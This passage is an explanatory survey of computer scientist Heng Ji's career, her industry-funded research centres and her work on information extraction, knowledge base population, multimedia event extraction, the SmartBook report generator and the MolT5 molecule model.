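# Heng Ji: her career and her research in information extraction and language models

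## Who is Heng Ji, and what posts has she held?

Heng Ji is a computer scientist and a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. She works in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and mainly on information extraction (IE), which involves automatically finding entities, relations and events in unstructured text, and later in images and video. She runs a research group, the BLENDER Lab, and is the founding director of two university centres, one funded by Amazon and the other by the bank Capital One. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in her field, made her a Fellow in December 2025, citing her contributions to IE, to the extraction of knowledge across languages and media, and to AI for science.

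### Information extraction and its scoring

Ji put the aim of the work simply in Amazon Science's *Helping people stay reliably informed, so they can make good choices*, a profile from 2023: to know "who did what, to whom, where and when". The task goes back to the Message Understanding Conferences, a series that DARPA, the US defence research agency, started in the late 1980s. Ralph Grishman, who later supervised Ji's doctorate, co-led the programme. A later US government evaluation programme, Automatic Content Extraction (ACE), supplied the definitions and data that IE researchers used for years, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from it. An invented news item is enough to show the terms at work:

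> Militants attacked a hotel in Basra on Monday. Anna Reyes, a reporter for the Courier, died inside the building. She was 34.

An entity is a thing in the world, such as Reyes, the hotel, the newspaper or the city. A mention is a stretch of text that refers to an entity by name, by description or, in ACE, by pronoun. "Anna Reyes", "a reporter for the Courier" and "She" are three mentions of one entity. Coreference resolution is deciding which mentions refer to the same entity. A relation is a link between two entities. In this item, one relation is that Reyes works for the Courier, and the other is that the hotel is in Basra.

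Events have more parts. The event trigger is the word that most directly signals the event, and an event argument is a participant, place or time that fills a role in it. A program that read the item correctly would produce something like this:

| Event | Trigger | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | "attacked" | attacker: militants; target: a hotel; place: Basra; time: Monday |
| Death | "died" | victim: Anna Reyes; place: the building |

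A program can't place the death in Basra from the second sentence alone. It has to work out that "the building" is the hotel from the first sentence, and then use the relation between the hotel and the city. One mistake can also lead to others. If the program misses "died", it has no death event, so it also misses the victim and the place.

Researchers score such output against the answers of human annotators. Precision (P) is the share of the program's answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the right answers that the program found. The usual single score is the F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P+R). All three are given here on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose the annotators marked 12 event arguments and the program returned eight, six of them correct. Its precision is 75, its recall is 50 and its F-measure is 60. The F-measure is low if either precision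 or recall is low. A program that returns only its surest answers might have a precision of 100 and a recall of 10. The ordinary average of those is 55, but the F-measure is about 18.

### From Tsinghua to Illinois

Ji earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computational linguistics at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and then a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. Her thesis, dated January 2008, examined how the separate stages of an information extraction system can correct one another.

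Her first faculty post was as an assistant professor at Queens College, part of the City University of New York. She founded the BLENDER Lab there, and its early work focused on combining information that programs extract from different languages, documents and media. From 2010 she coordinated the annual US government evaluations of knowledge base population, the task of filling a database with facts from a large collection of documents.

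In 2013 she moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State as a tenured associate professor and took the Edward P. Hamilton Development Chair, which an alumnus had endowed in 1976 to reward outstanding faculty. The university's announcement, *Beyond the Keyword* (2013), is also a good record of what her group was building before large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict and generate language. She complained at the time that search engines made people think up clever keywords, let them search only in their own language, and returned thousands of documents.

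One of the group's programs was for reporters at The New York Times who wanted to find breaking news on Twitter. People describe the same event in different words, so the program had to recognise which messages were about the same event. The team labelled a sample of messages by hand, and a machine learning algorithm applied what it had learned from the sample to new messages. The group also had a search system for questions in ordinary language. It analysed the grammar and the meaning of the words, looked for matches across web pages, blogs and social media, and arranged the results in a table like the summary box on a Wikipedia biography. Ji said that by "big data" her group meant the diversity of the information more than its size, which is close to the lab's founding idea.

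She joined the computer science faculty at Illinois as a full professor in autumn 2019. *Illinois CS Adds Eight New Faculty* (Mercer, 2019) lists her specialities as information extraction and knowledge base population. Her department is now part of the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, and she is also affiliated with electrical and computer engineering and the Coordinated Science Laboratory. *People*, a staff list from ASKS, one of her two centres, also lists her as the school's associate director for research. Her official biography, Siebel School's *Heng Ji*, omits that title, so the title may be recent.

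Other researchers share her name, which can complicate counts of her papers. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the Illinois professor as "Heng Ji 0001" and keeps a separate page, *Heng Ji*, for papers it has not matched to a particular person, including a 2025 paper on security vulnerabilities.

### Honours

Heng Ji's official biography has a long list of awards, many of them research grants from companies such as Google, IBM and Bosch. A few are better evidence of how other researchers see her work.

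The National Science Foundation gave Ji a CAREER award in 2009, a multi-year grant for early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. It paid for work on extracting and tracking events across documents and languages. In 2013 the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems put her on its list "AI's 10 to Watch". According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the list recognises young researchers who have "made impressive research contributions and had an impact in the literature". The World Economic Forum chose her as a Young Scientist in 2016 and 2017, and made her a member of its council on the future of computing, an advisory role.

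Her group won the best demonstration paper award, which is for papers presenting working software, at the ACL's annual conference in 2020 and at the conference of its North American chapter, NAACL, in 2021. Two outstanding paper awards followed at NAACL in 2024. In its list of members, Blender Lab credits these two awards to the doctoral students Chi Han, who studies the inner workings of LLMs, and Xingyao Wang, who works on LLM agents. Han also won an outstanding paper award at the ACL's own 2024 conference.

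The ACL fellowship is the broadest of these honours because it covers a whole career. ACL started the programme in 2011 and announced its 11 Fellows for 2025, including Ji, on 10 December 2025. In *Heng Ji named ACL Fellow* (San Miguel, 2026), she thanked Grishman for shaping her curiosity.

### Amazon Scholar and AICE

Amazon Scholars are academics who work on the company's problems part-time while keeping their university posts. Ji said she chose Amazon because it gave her real-world problems, and that she liked that it measured success differently, by whether ideas end up in systems that customers use. In 2023, Amazon Science wrote that she was working with the company's LLM teams on projects that included reducing hallucination, meaning output that neither the model's sources nor the facts support.

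The dates of her time as an Amazon Scholar are slightly unclear. San Miguel, writing for the university in April 2026, gave them as 2020 to 2025. According to Amazon's 2023 profile, she had worked with the company's Alexa voice assistant organisation "since March". Both could be right if she was a Scholar elsewhere in the company before joining Alexa. The Siebel School's undated biography still lists her as a current Scholar, but it is probably out of date.

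Also in March 2023, Amazon and the university launched the Amazon-Illinois Center on AI for Interactive Conversational Experiences (AICE), with Ji as founding director. Illinois faculty had already received 23 Amazon Research Awards since 2017, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon launches the AICE Center at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign*. The centre's first aim was to develop conversational AI that understands context and emotion, adapts to the user and reads non-verbal signals. Its kickoff event on 26 September 2023 featured talks and panels by Illinois professors and Amazon scientists (Renwald, 2023, *AICE celebrates inaugural event*).

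Amazon funds faculty projects and fellowships for doctoral students. Under AICE's *Call for Proposals 2025-2026*, each project grant pays for one doctoral research assistant and two to four weeks of summer salary for the professors who lead the project, and Amazon scientists help advise the students. A grant of this size would not pay for training a large model. The centre also planned to fund one or two larger, riskier projects in the same round, for teams of several professors.

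In the 2024 round, AICE invited professors to submit a one-page abstract first, so that Amazon could tell them whether it would want to collaborate and whether the project fitted "industry goals". Professors could skip this step and submit a full proposal, but the feedback probably pulled proposals towards what Amazon finds useful, and the centre was open about wanting that. AICE still funded work on the technology's faults. The first five projects, listed in Amazon Science's *Amazon and UIUC announce inaugural slate of funded research projects*, included one on formally certifying the fairness of LLMs and another on getting a model to detect when it should have low confidence in an answer.

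AICE chooses fellows through a separate competition. AICE's *First Call for PhD Fellowship Nominations 2025-2026* requires candidates to be in at least the third year of a doctorate, to have passed their qualifying exams and to hold no fellowship from another company. Candidates submit a research proposal of up to three pages, a CV and a letter from their thesis advisor. The judges consider the importance and novelty of the research, its fit with the centre's themes, its wider impact and the candidate's potential as a leader. The award covers nine months of a half-time research assistantship, tuition and up to $5,000 for travel. Its total value is about $60,000 in this call and about $70,000 in the version on the centre's website, AICE's *Call for Fellowships*.

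Each fellow gets an Amazon scientist as a mentor and can apply for a summer internship at the company. The first two, in 2023, were Ming Zhong and Steeve Huang. Huang, a member of Ji's lab, worked on detecting and correcting false information. Chi Han, another of her students, later became a fellow. Ji is the thesis advisor of two of the four fellows listed in AICE's *People*.

San Miguel (2024) reported in *AICE Holds Second Annual Fall Research Symposium* that, by the autumn of 2024, Ji said the centre had expanded from conversational AI to "everything AI". It had received 42 project proposals and 18 fellowship proposals, and almost every AI professor on campus had submitted at least one. Its researchers had published more than 20 papers in the first year.

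The figures for 2025 are much larger. Ji told a symposium that October that Amazon was sponsoring more than 10 research projects at Illinois and had awarded 20 new doctoral fellowships in AI. More than 70 Illinois doctoral students went to Amazon that year as interns or full-time researchers, which she called the largest number of interns from any university. San Miguel (2026), in *AICE forges ahead with a look back*, presented these figures as the centre's progress. But AICE's calls for that year offered only about two fellowships and a handful of projects, so the totals probably include Amazon's support for Illinois as a whole. The members' list of Ji's lab supports this reading, since it lists "Amazon AICE" fellows separately from "Amazon" fellows.

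At the next symposium, in April 2026, Ji reported more than 30 papers with Amazon partners and 10 keynotes, invited talks and tutorials. These are the centre's own counts. They are good evidence that many people and papers move between the two institutions, but they don't measure how much of the research has ended up in Amazon's products.

Ji seems to have handed over the daily running of AICE in 2026. In February, San Miguel described Dilek Hakkani-Tür, an Illinois professor who works on dialogue systems, as the centre's associate director. By June, San Miguel was describing Hakkani-Tür as the director and Ji as the founding director, in *AICE Symposium celebrates center's continued collaborative success* (2026).

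### ASKS

Ji's second centre, the Center for Generative AI Safety, Knowledge Systems, and Cybersecurity (ASKS), has a narrower brief. Capital One and the university launched it in June 2025, with Ji as director and Gang Wang, who works on internet security, as associate director. It aims to help generative models handle real-time information accurately and safely, which matters to a bank and is close to Ji's existing research.

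Capital One pledged $3 million over five years. According to Adams (2025), in *Capital One and University of Illinois Launch ASKS Center*, the money supports faculty projects and doctoral fellowships. Professors submit proposals and nominate students once a year. An advisory board makes the awards, and its members include Illinois professors and two of Capital One's vice presidents for AI.

### The BLENDER Lab today

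Ji founded Blender Lab at Queens College and brought it with her to Illinois. In April 2026 the lab listed 17 doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers, one of whom had an end date of 2025, as well as a visiting faculty member and several master's, visiting and rotating students. Four of the doctoral students have a second advisor. Two of those advisors, Martin Burke and Huimin Zhao, work in chemistry and bioengineering.

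Nine of Ji's 17 doctoral students have held an internship at Amazon or a fellowship from Amazon or Capital One, the two companies that sponsor Ji. Students in the lab, including some of those nine, have also interned at Meta, Google, Apple, Adobe and Salesforce. Xingyao Wang took leave in 2024 and 2025 after co-founding a company, AllHands AI.

The 17 students' research topics include LLM agents, video understanding, world models, the interpretability of language models and AI for bioengineering. None of the students lists information extraction, by that name, as a research topic.

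## What did she contribute to information extraction from text?

When Ji began her doctorate, most IE systems were pipelines. One program found the names in a text, another worked out which mentions belonged together, and others then looked for relations and events. Each stage passed a single answer to the next. If the first program cut a name short or mistook a person for a company, every later program had to work with the mistake, and none could send a correction back. In her doctoral thesis, *Improving Information Extraction and Translation Using Component Interactions*, Ji (2008) argued that this was why whole systems could do poorly even when each stage looked good by itself. Overall performance had been stuck at about 60% to 70%.

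Some researchers had replaced the pipeline with one large classifier that made several kinds of decision at once. Fewer errors accumulated, but the classifier needed a huge number of features, and one decision could no longer build on another. Ji kept the pipeline and had it pass along several possible answers.

### Re-ranking in the thesis

Her main test was name tagging, which means finding the names in a text and labelling each as a person, an organisation, a place and so on. The method has five steps:

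1. A statistical name tagger, which looks mostly at neighbouring words, produces the N best labellings of a sentence. N is between 1 and 30, and is larger when the top two labellings have similar probabilities.
2. The later stages run on every one of these labellings.
3. The program turns their results into features, such as the number of other mentions that refer to each name.
4. A second model, trained on sentences with known answers, uses the features to re-rank the labellings.
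5. The system outputs the labelling that is now at the top.

In the sentence "Slobodan Milosevic was born in Serbia", the tagger's first choice might label Serbia as a person and miss Milosevic, and its second might find only "Slobodan". If the third is right, the re-ranker can move it up because it fits a common pattern for births, with a person's full name before the verb and a place after it.

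In English, verbs helped to identify a name's type. Ji counted which types of name appeared as the subject and the object of each verb in the training data. For a name that was the subject of "hire", the estimated probability was 0.18 for an organisation, 0.03 for a country or city, and zero for a person. For the object of "hire", it was 0.15 for a person and zero for the other two. So if it is unclear whether an unfamiliar name is a person or a company, whether the name is the subject or object of "hire" helps to settle it. People do hire people, and the zero for personal subjects comes from a limited sample, but it did little harm because the re-ranker used these probabilities as one feature among many.

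Coreference was even more informative, because news stories tend to mention real people and organisations more than once, while tagging mistakes often appear only once. Of the Chinese person names the tagger was unsure about, 43.9% were correct if the system found a single mention, compared with 87.1% if it found two.

But 62% of coreference links cross a sentence boundary, so the best labelling of one sentence can depend on the labelling of another. Ji therefore re-ranked the labellings in passes. The early passes used evidence from within the sentence, and the last one compared each sentence with the current best labellings of the others. The system stopped re-ranking a sentence as soon as its confidence in the labelling was high enough.

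She tested the Chinese system on 100 texts containing 2,813 names, and measured the effect of each type of evidence as she added it:

| Chinese name tagging | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Original tagger | 87.5 |
| With name structure and local context | 88.4 |
| With relations added | 89.3 |
| With events added | 89.9 |
| With coreference across documents added | 91.2 |
| Oracle, best of up to 30 labellings | 96.8 |

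Name structure and coreference mainly corrected the boundaries of names, while relations and events were better at correcting the types of names. Events added the least because only 11% of the test sentences contained an event of a type that ACE defined. Ji had to add other common verbs and nouns to reach about a third of the sentences.

The oracle score is what the system would get if it always picked the best labelling on the list. It shows that the list usually contained a very good answer, and that re-ranking achieved about 40% of the possible gain. In English, re-ranking achieved only 16% of the possible gain, raising the F-measure from 86.5 to 87.8 when the oracle score was 94.6, on a small test of 20 texts and 743 names.

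Two human annotators scored 92.5 and 92.7 in Chinese, not far above the system. The comparison is rough because the annotators' scores come from the preparation of the 2005 ACE data, while the system was tested on texts from the 2004 data. The annotators also made different mistakes from the system. More than half of the annotator errors that Ji analysed were names the person had overlooked.

The thesis applied the same idea to coreference. A news story about the disputed Florida vote of 2000 mentions a lawyer for Al Gore and, later, a lawyer for George W. Bush. A program that matches words could easily treat the two lawyers as one person. But they have the same kind of relation to different people, so they are probably not the same person. Using this relation evidence raised the coreference F-measure from 81.9 to 83.7 on 65 English texts and from 75.6 to 76.3 on 100 Chinese texts. The gains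 were small but statistically significant.

Ji also used translation to find mistakes in the names her system had tagged. Written Chinese has no capital letters and no spaces between words, so it is hard to tell where a name begins and ends. Ji ran the tagged names through a Chinese-to-English translation program and compared the results. Mentions of the same entity should have matching translations, and in human-checked data at least 99% of pairs did, whether they named people, places or organisations. In one article, the tagger had cut a Canadian politician's name short, which gave the translation "Mili". Other mentions of him gave "Miliken", so the system restored the missing character.

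On 67 news texts, this raised the F-measure for Chinese name tagging from 87.3 to 89.2, and for entity translation from 35.1 to 38.3. Translation was still poor, and sometimes it made the tagging worse. The place name "Tuertuli" was new to the translation program, which rendered it as "plans", so the system wrongly stopped treating it as a name.

### Evidence from other documents

Ji and Grishman then used information from outside the article. In 1995 the computer scientist David Yarowsky had used the fact that a word tends to keep one sense throughout a text. *Refining Event Extraction through Cross-document Inference* (Ji and Grishman, 2008) extended this idea from one text to a cluster of texts on the same topic. For each test article, their system retrieved 25 related articles from a collection of 278,108 and extracted events from all of them.

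One test article described the "breakneck advance towards Baghdad", but the original extractor missed the event. In its training data, "advance" had signalled movement in only 31% of 16 cases, and the pattern "advance towards" a place never appeared. The training data did include "advance on" a place, which related articles also used. Across the test article and those related articles, "advance" signalled movement in 89% of 27 cases, which was enough to label the original sentence.

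The same reasoning can remove an event that was extracted by mistake. The extractor had labeled a sentence about Vladimir Putin's standing being "hurt" as a report of an injury, but none of the related articles used the word that way. Ji and Grishman also assumed that an entity usually plays the same role in events of the same type across a cluster. If several articles have Vivendi selling assets, it is probably the seller in a vaguer sentence too.

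They wrote nine rules to apply these ideas. Some rules deleted triggers and arguments with little support, and others spread well-supported labels to places where the extractor had found nothing. On 40 news articles, the rules raised the F-measure from 59.7 to 67.3 for triggers and from 36.6 to 42.6 for arguments, without more hand-labelled data.

The cluster of related articles helped mostly with triggers. Consistency within the single article had already raised the argument score to 40.7, and the cluster added only 1.9 points. Trigger recall rose from 53.5 to 76.4, but precision fell from 67.6 to 60.2. Ji and Grishman had tuned their thresholds on only ten articles, and the thresholds were too lenient. Many of the false alarms were verbs such as "take" and "get", which signal an event only in combination with other words.

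The system's score on triggers fell between those of two human annotators, who scored 59.3 and 72.0 on 28 of the articles. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 40.3, which makes this result less impressive. Both annotators scored well above the system on arguments, at 55.3 and 62.4.

### Joint extraction: Qi Li and OneIE

Re-ranking and cross-document rules both correct decisions that separate programs have already made. Qi Li, Ji's doctoral student at Rensselaer, built a model that makes those decisions together. *Joint Information Extraction* (Li, 2015) represents the facts in a sentence as a graph whose nodes are entity mentions and event triggers and whose edges are relations and event arguments.

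His example was "The tire maker still employs 1,400." A program cannot tell from the number alone that it refers to people, but the verb "employs" strongly suggests an employment relation, which needs a person at one end. A joint model can consider the entity and the relation together, while a pipeline has to identify the entity first.

The model gives each possible graph z for a sentence x a score, w · f(x, z). Here f(x, z) is a list of the features present in the sentence and graph, and w is a list of learned weights. Li trained it with a structured perceptron, a simple learning method. If the model's best graph z differs from the correct graph y, training changes the weights:

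w ← w + f(x, y) − f(x, z)

This raises the weights of features in the correct graph and lowers those of features in the wrong one. Features in both graphs cancel out.

There are far too many possible graphs to score them all. Li used beam search, which builds graphs from left to right and keeps only the best few partial graphs at each step, eight in his main tests. The correct graph can score poorly early on and be dropped. When that happened in training, the program stopped there and updated the weights using only the partial graphs. Waiting until the end of the sentence could have produced a useless correction, since the complete correct graph might already have scored higher than the one the search found.

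This approximate search lets the model use global features, which depend on several decisions at once. Another of Li's examples is the sentence "In Baghdad, a cameraman died when an American tank fired on the Palestine Hotel." An attack rarely has two separate places, so if Baghdad is the place, the hotel is more likely to be the target. The cameraman, as the victim of the death, is probably also a target of the attack. Ji and Grishman had written their consistency rules by hand, whereas Li's model learned from data how much weight to give each such pattern.

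Li first tested the model on 40 news articles with the correct entity mentions supplied. The F-measure for event arguments was 44.0 with a pipeline, 49.4 with joint extraction and 52.7 once he added global features. The score for triggers rose only from 65.9 to 66.8, and global features made no real difference to it.

A harder test on 80 documents required the model to find everything from raw text:

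| Task | Pipeline F-measure | Joint model F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Entity mentions | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Relations | 51.6 | 52.0 |
| Event triggers | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| Event arguments | 35.7 | 45.6 |

Arguments gained the most, which makes sense because they depend on both the trigger and the entity being right. Their precision hardly changed, but recall rose from 24.6 to 35.3. A different training rule raised the argument score to 47.9. The joint model was slower than the pipeline, taking 800 seconds to search for its answers on the test data compared with 33.

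Li also examined 200 of the remaining errors. Avoiding about 39% of them required knowledge of the world, as in a sentence where a man "threw" a child out of a window, which is an attack only because of what he threw. Another 24% involved words that were rare or absent in the training data. Of the 654 triggers in the test set, 77 had never appeared in training.

Neural networks can help systems handle unfamiliar words because they can learn vocabulary from huge amounts of unlabelled text. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2020) added them to the joint approach in OneIE, a system presented in *A Joint Neural Model for Information Extraction with Global Features*. OneIE starts with BERT, a pre-trained network that represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting its context. It then identifies the entity mentions and triggers, scores the possible labels for nodes and edges, and searches for the best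 graph.

OneIE kept Li's central idea, and Lin and colleagues motivated it with the same link between the victim of a death and the victim of an attack. OneIE set new records on every subtask in 2020. Global features still improved its results, so better word representations had not made them redundant. Because it used no language-specific features, it was easier to adapt to new languages than Ji's early Chinese system, which used hand-built knowledge of names.

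### Knowledge base population

Even a perfect sentence-level extractor would not give a reader a reliable set of facts. When Li ran a strong extractor over 381,588 news documents, it returned more than ten different wrong countries or regions as Osama bin Laden's location. Knowledge base population aims to combine evidence from a whole collection of documents. Ji coordinated the evaluations of this task run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

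One of the two core tasks was entity linking, in which a program receives a name in a document and has to find the matching entry in a database or report that there isn't one. NIST (2012) used a database derived from English Wikipedia. The other task was slot filling, in which the program receives an entity and searches the collection for predefined attributes, such as the age, employer and spouse of the invented reporter Anna Reyes.

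Under ACE, systems had mostly worked on one document at a time. In *Overview of the TAC2010 Knowledge Base Population (KBP) Track*, Ji, Grishman and colleagues (2010) described a collection of more than a million documents that the organisers had deliberately not selected for relevance. This is closer to real use, where most documents contain nothing about the person being searched for.

NIST scored slot filling by precision, recall and F-measure. Entity linking also needed a measure of whether programs could tell missing entities apart. If two unrelated people named John Smith are both missing from the database, a program can correctly report "no entry" for every mention without distinguishing the two men. Ji, Grishman and Dang (2011), in *Overview of the TAC2011 Knowledge Base Population (KBP) Track*, therefore required programs to group the mentions of missing entities, and introduced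 a metric that also scored the grouping.

The 2011 round also added linking across languages and a task on identifying when a fact was true, since a person's employer or spouse can change. The organisers had to correct the slot-filling guidelines and the annotated data. Even people found it hard to judge consistently which answers were correct.

Later rounds gave programs less help. In the "cold start" task of 2012, programs began with an empty database and had to build it from text. *Overview of TAC-KBP2015 Tri-lingual Entity Discovery and Linking* (Ji, Nothman and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2015 they had to work from raw documents in English, Chinese and Spanish. A year later the collection for this task had 90,003 documents, and Ji and Nothman (2016) set out to measure how finding and linking entities affected the later step of slot filling. Ji had also studied how far early mistakes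 spread in her thesis, on a much smaller scale.

### Language models and trained extractors

All the extractors above learned from text that people had annotated. An LLM can attempt the task with only a description of the event types and a few examples in its prompt, which helps a lot when there is no annotated data.

Its accuracy has been less convincing. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on extracting the who, what, when, where, why and how of events, reviews the evidence on event arguments. In the broadest comparison it cites, Huang and colleagues, including Ji, re-tested 14 methods on 16 datasets under the same conditions. LLMs given a few examples did far worse than much smaller models trained on annotated data. But that comparison is more than a year old, and LLMs have improved quickly since, so the gap is probably smaller with the best current models.

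Better prompting methods have also narrowed the gap. In Code4Struct, from Ji's own lab, the LLM writes each event as a Python object with a named slot for each argument. *ANCHOR* lists Code4Struct among the methods that have matched or beaten trained models on certain benchmarks. *Extracting Events Like Code* (2025) divides the work among several LLM agents, one of which checks each answer against the definition of the event. Its tests include ACE 2005, which has the same 33 event types that Ji and Grishman used in 2008.

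Training a small language model is another option, and a larger or newer one isn't always better. *A Multimodal Text- and Graph-Based Approach for Open-Domain Event Extraction from Documents* (2026) compared several small models on questions of who, what, when, where and why. T5-Large, an older model, scored 73.0 overall on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, and a newer Llama model with a billion parameters scored 71.3. T5-Large scored 89.4 on when an event happened but only 60.7 on what happened.

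A small trained extractor is therefore still a sensible choice for a fixed set of event types with plenty of annotated examples, and it takes little compute to run over a large collection. An LLM is easier to start with when a new event type has no annotated examples.

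## How did her research extend to images, situation reports and molecules?

Ji told Amazon Science that she tends to "see everything as a foreign language", including images, videos and molecules. Her group applied its earlier task of finding events and their arguments to images and video. Its work on situation reports and molecules went beyond that task, because the programs had to write something new.

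### Events in text and images

News articles often leave out things that their photographs show. Manling Li, one of Ji's doctoral students at Illinois, studied this with Alireza Zareian of Columbia University and other colleagues in *Cross-media Structured Common Space for Multimedia Event Extraction* (2020). They sampled 100 Voice of America articles and found that 33% of the images showed an event argument that the text never mentioned. In one article, the text mentioned the people involved in a transport event, but only the photograph showed the truck.

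A photograph can also mislead without its text. An image-only program classified a crowd outside the US Supreme Court as a demonstration, but according to the article, the people were celebrating a ruling on same-sex marriage.

Li's system, WASE, turns every sentence and image into a graph. In a sentence graph, the nodes are words and the edges show their roles in the sentence's meaning. An image graph has a verb at its centre, such as "destroying", and the objects around it have roles, such as the ship being destroyed. A neural network then represents each node as a list of 300 numbers that also reflects its neighbours. Sentences and images share the same space, so one classifier can label events in both.

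One version of WASE finds the objects in an image with an object detector, which draws accurate boxes but recognizes only 600 types of object. The other computes a heat map for each role, showing where in the image the attacker or the vehicle, for example, is likely to be. It can find objects outside those 600 types, such as a stretcher, but its boxes are less precise.

Marking the same events in both text and images is expensive, so Li and her colleagues trained WASE without any such data. The text side learned from ACE, and the image side from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with verbs and roles. To connect the two, they used Voice of America photographs and their captions. WASE knew which caption belonged to which photograph, but it had to work out for itself which word went with which object. It compared each word with a weighted mix of the objects, did the same for each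 object and the words, and added up the distances to get a total distance d. Training then reduced this loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + d(caption, its own photograph) − d(caption, a random photograph))

The loss reaches zero when the right photograph is closer to the caption than the random one by at least 1.

Given a new article, WASE pairs each sentence with the closest image and adds information from the image to the words, adding more when the match is closer. If the sentence and image are similar enough and contain events of the same type, WASE treats the two events as one.

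To test it, the team annotated 245 articles with 6,167 sentences and 1,014 images. They marked 1,297 events in the text and 391 in the images, covering eight ACE types such as attacks, arrests and meetings. They chose articles with many events and more than four images, so the benchmark has more events and images per article than ordinary news.

| F-measure on text and images together | Events | Event arguments |
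|---|---|---|
| Best text-only model | 38.1 | 16.4 |
| Best image-only model | 25.4 | 4.9 |
| Best model using both, without graphs | 42.5 | 16.1 |
| WASE with object detector | 50.8 | 19.2 |
| WASE with heat maps | 49.1 | 19.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the best text-only model on events was in recall, which rose from 34.6 to 62.1. Some of that gain was inevitable, since a text-only model can't find an event that appears only in a photograph. The gains on each medium alone are a better sign. With training on both media, the F-measure for events rose from 40.1 to 49.9 on images and from 48.7 to 50.6 on text.

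The argument scores were poor, especially for images, where the best was 11.9. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped substantially with the annotators' box, and in a picture of a crowd the heat map tended to spread over everything. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose models can take text and images together without a separate network for each.

### GAIA and RESIN

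Li and Zareian also led the work on GAIA, a much larger system that DARPA helped to fund. *GAIA* (Li, Zareian and colleagues, 2020) describes how one branch of the system builds a knowledge base from English, Russian and Ukrainian text, while another builds one from images and video. The system then merges the two knowledge bases, which is fairly easy because both use the same 187 entity types and 144 event types.

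In one example, an article mentioned "troops" without making clear whose they were. The image branch recognised a Ukrainian flag in the photograph, and GAIA matched the troops in the text to the people in the picture, which suggested that they were Ukrainian. This kind of inference is useful but risky. GAIA had a rule linking a person holding a country's flag to that country, which would give the wrong result for a foreign supporter or someone holding a captured flag.

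GAIA won the ACL's best demonstration award in 2020. According to NAACL's *Best Demo Award* (2021), the following year's NAACL winner was a system that builds a knowledge graph from papers on COVID-19 and generates reports on existing drugs that might treat the disease. The group presented GAIA's successor, RESIN, at the same conference, but it did not win the award.

RESIN put more emphasis on how events fit together. Its input is a set of documents about one complicated event, such as a bombing, in English and Spanish and in the form of text, speech, images and video. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RESIN*, described a long chain of components:

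1. Speech recognition turns any audio into text.
2. OneIE, the group's joint extractor from 2020, finds entities, relations and events in each sentence.
3. A language model looks for arguments in neighbouring sentences by filling in a template, such as "arg1 transported arg2 in arg3 from arg4 place to arg5 place".
4. Coreference programs link mentions of the same entity or event across documents and languages.
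5. Two other models put the events in order of time.
6. An image program takes one frame per second of video, looks for events in it and links them to matching events in the text.
7. RESIN compares the result with a library of schemas, which are templates of how such events usually unfold, and merges it with the best match.

The output is a graph of events in chronological order, with the people, places and objects involved in each. In one example, the events went from arrests to charges, a trial and a sentence. The schemas came from Wikipedia articles and were then edited by hand. The car bombing schema has 34 steps and 45 links showing their order.

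In a test on 11 complex events, RESIN extracted 3,180 events from 139 documents, 1,213 images and 31 videos. It filled 958 of the 1,738 steps (55%) in the schemas it had chosen, but Wen and colleagues did not report how many of the filled steps were correct. Tested separately, the English extractor scored 64.1 for triggers and 49.7 for arguments, so RESIN had the pipeline problem from Ji's thesis on a larger scale.

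A year later the group extended the system to 11 kinds of news event and added prediction. *RESIN-11* (2022) uses the schemas both to organise what has happened and to suggest what may happen next.

### SmartBook

An analyst probably wants a readable report more than a graph. In 2022 Ji came across Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that was producing an analysis of the crisis in Ukraine every two weeks. She told Amazon Science that she wanted to automate the first draft so that the staff could spend their time adding expertise and recommendations.

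Her group built a system called SmartBook, which Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested on news about the war. Manling Li, a co-author of the paper, has since moved to Northwestern University.

SmartBook divides the news into two-week periods. It groups the daily news summaries from each period by their wording, and each group becomes a chapter on one major event. A small language model writes the chapter title, and SmartBook searches Google News with that title to find more articles.

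GPT-4 then generates strategic questions from articles about the event, such as questions about the motives behind an attack or its likely consequences. Another model removes duplicates, and the remaining questions become the section headings. For each question, a question-answering model picks out claims from the articles, and a second model checks whether they address the question. GPT-4 writes the summary from only the five best passages and has to cite them. Readers can trace each claim to its source and see a rating of the source's political bias.

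In the paper's evaluations, ten intelligence analysts tried SmartBook, and eight agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. In a separate review of 125 questions, at least 82% had some strategic value. Student evaluators also compared 50 SmartBook summaries with those of a language model that could search the web. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave SmartBook 4.17 for usefulness and the web-search model 3.83. Both used GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence about how SmartBook would compare with current systems.

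The best-known result comes from a study in which one expert analyst edited 94 summaries to a professional standard and deleted 2.3% of the text. Ji took this as a sign that SmartBook gives analysts a good starting point. That seems fair, since the analyst also left 15% of the summaries unchanged.

But the figure is not an error rate, since changing a single word can fix a summary that gives the wrong number of casualties or the wrong side in an attack. The analyst also added a great deal, with insertions of 49.6%. When Gangi Reddy and colleagues asked the analyst to classify the faults in the summaries that needed changes, more than half were missing information, but 18.6% were inaccuracies.

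The citations were weaker than the 2% figure might suggest. Although 97% of sentences had one, an automatic checker found that the cited passages fully supported only 69.2% of sentences. Some of the others may still have been true, and the checker makes mistakes. SmartBook also doesn't check whether its news sources are right, so a summary can repeat an article's false claim with a correct citation, and an editor may well leave it in.

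### MolT5 and the later chemistry work

Ji's more distant goal in working with molecules is for a doctor to describe the drug a patient needs in a few sentences and get back its exact structure. *Translation between Molecules and Natural Language* (Edwards, Lai and colleagues, 2022) took a first step towards this with a model called MolT5.

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of characters called a SMILES string, which uses letters for atoms, numbers for rings and brackets for branches. Ethanol, for instance, is CCO. MolT5 treats SMILES as a language to translate, so it can describe a molecule in words or write a molecule that fits a description.

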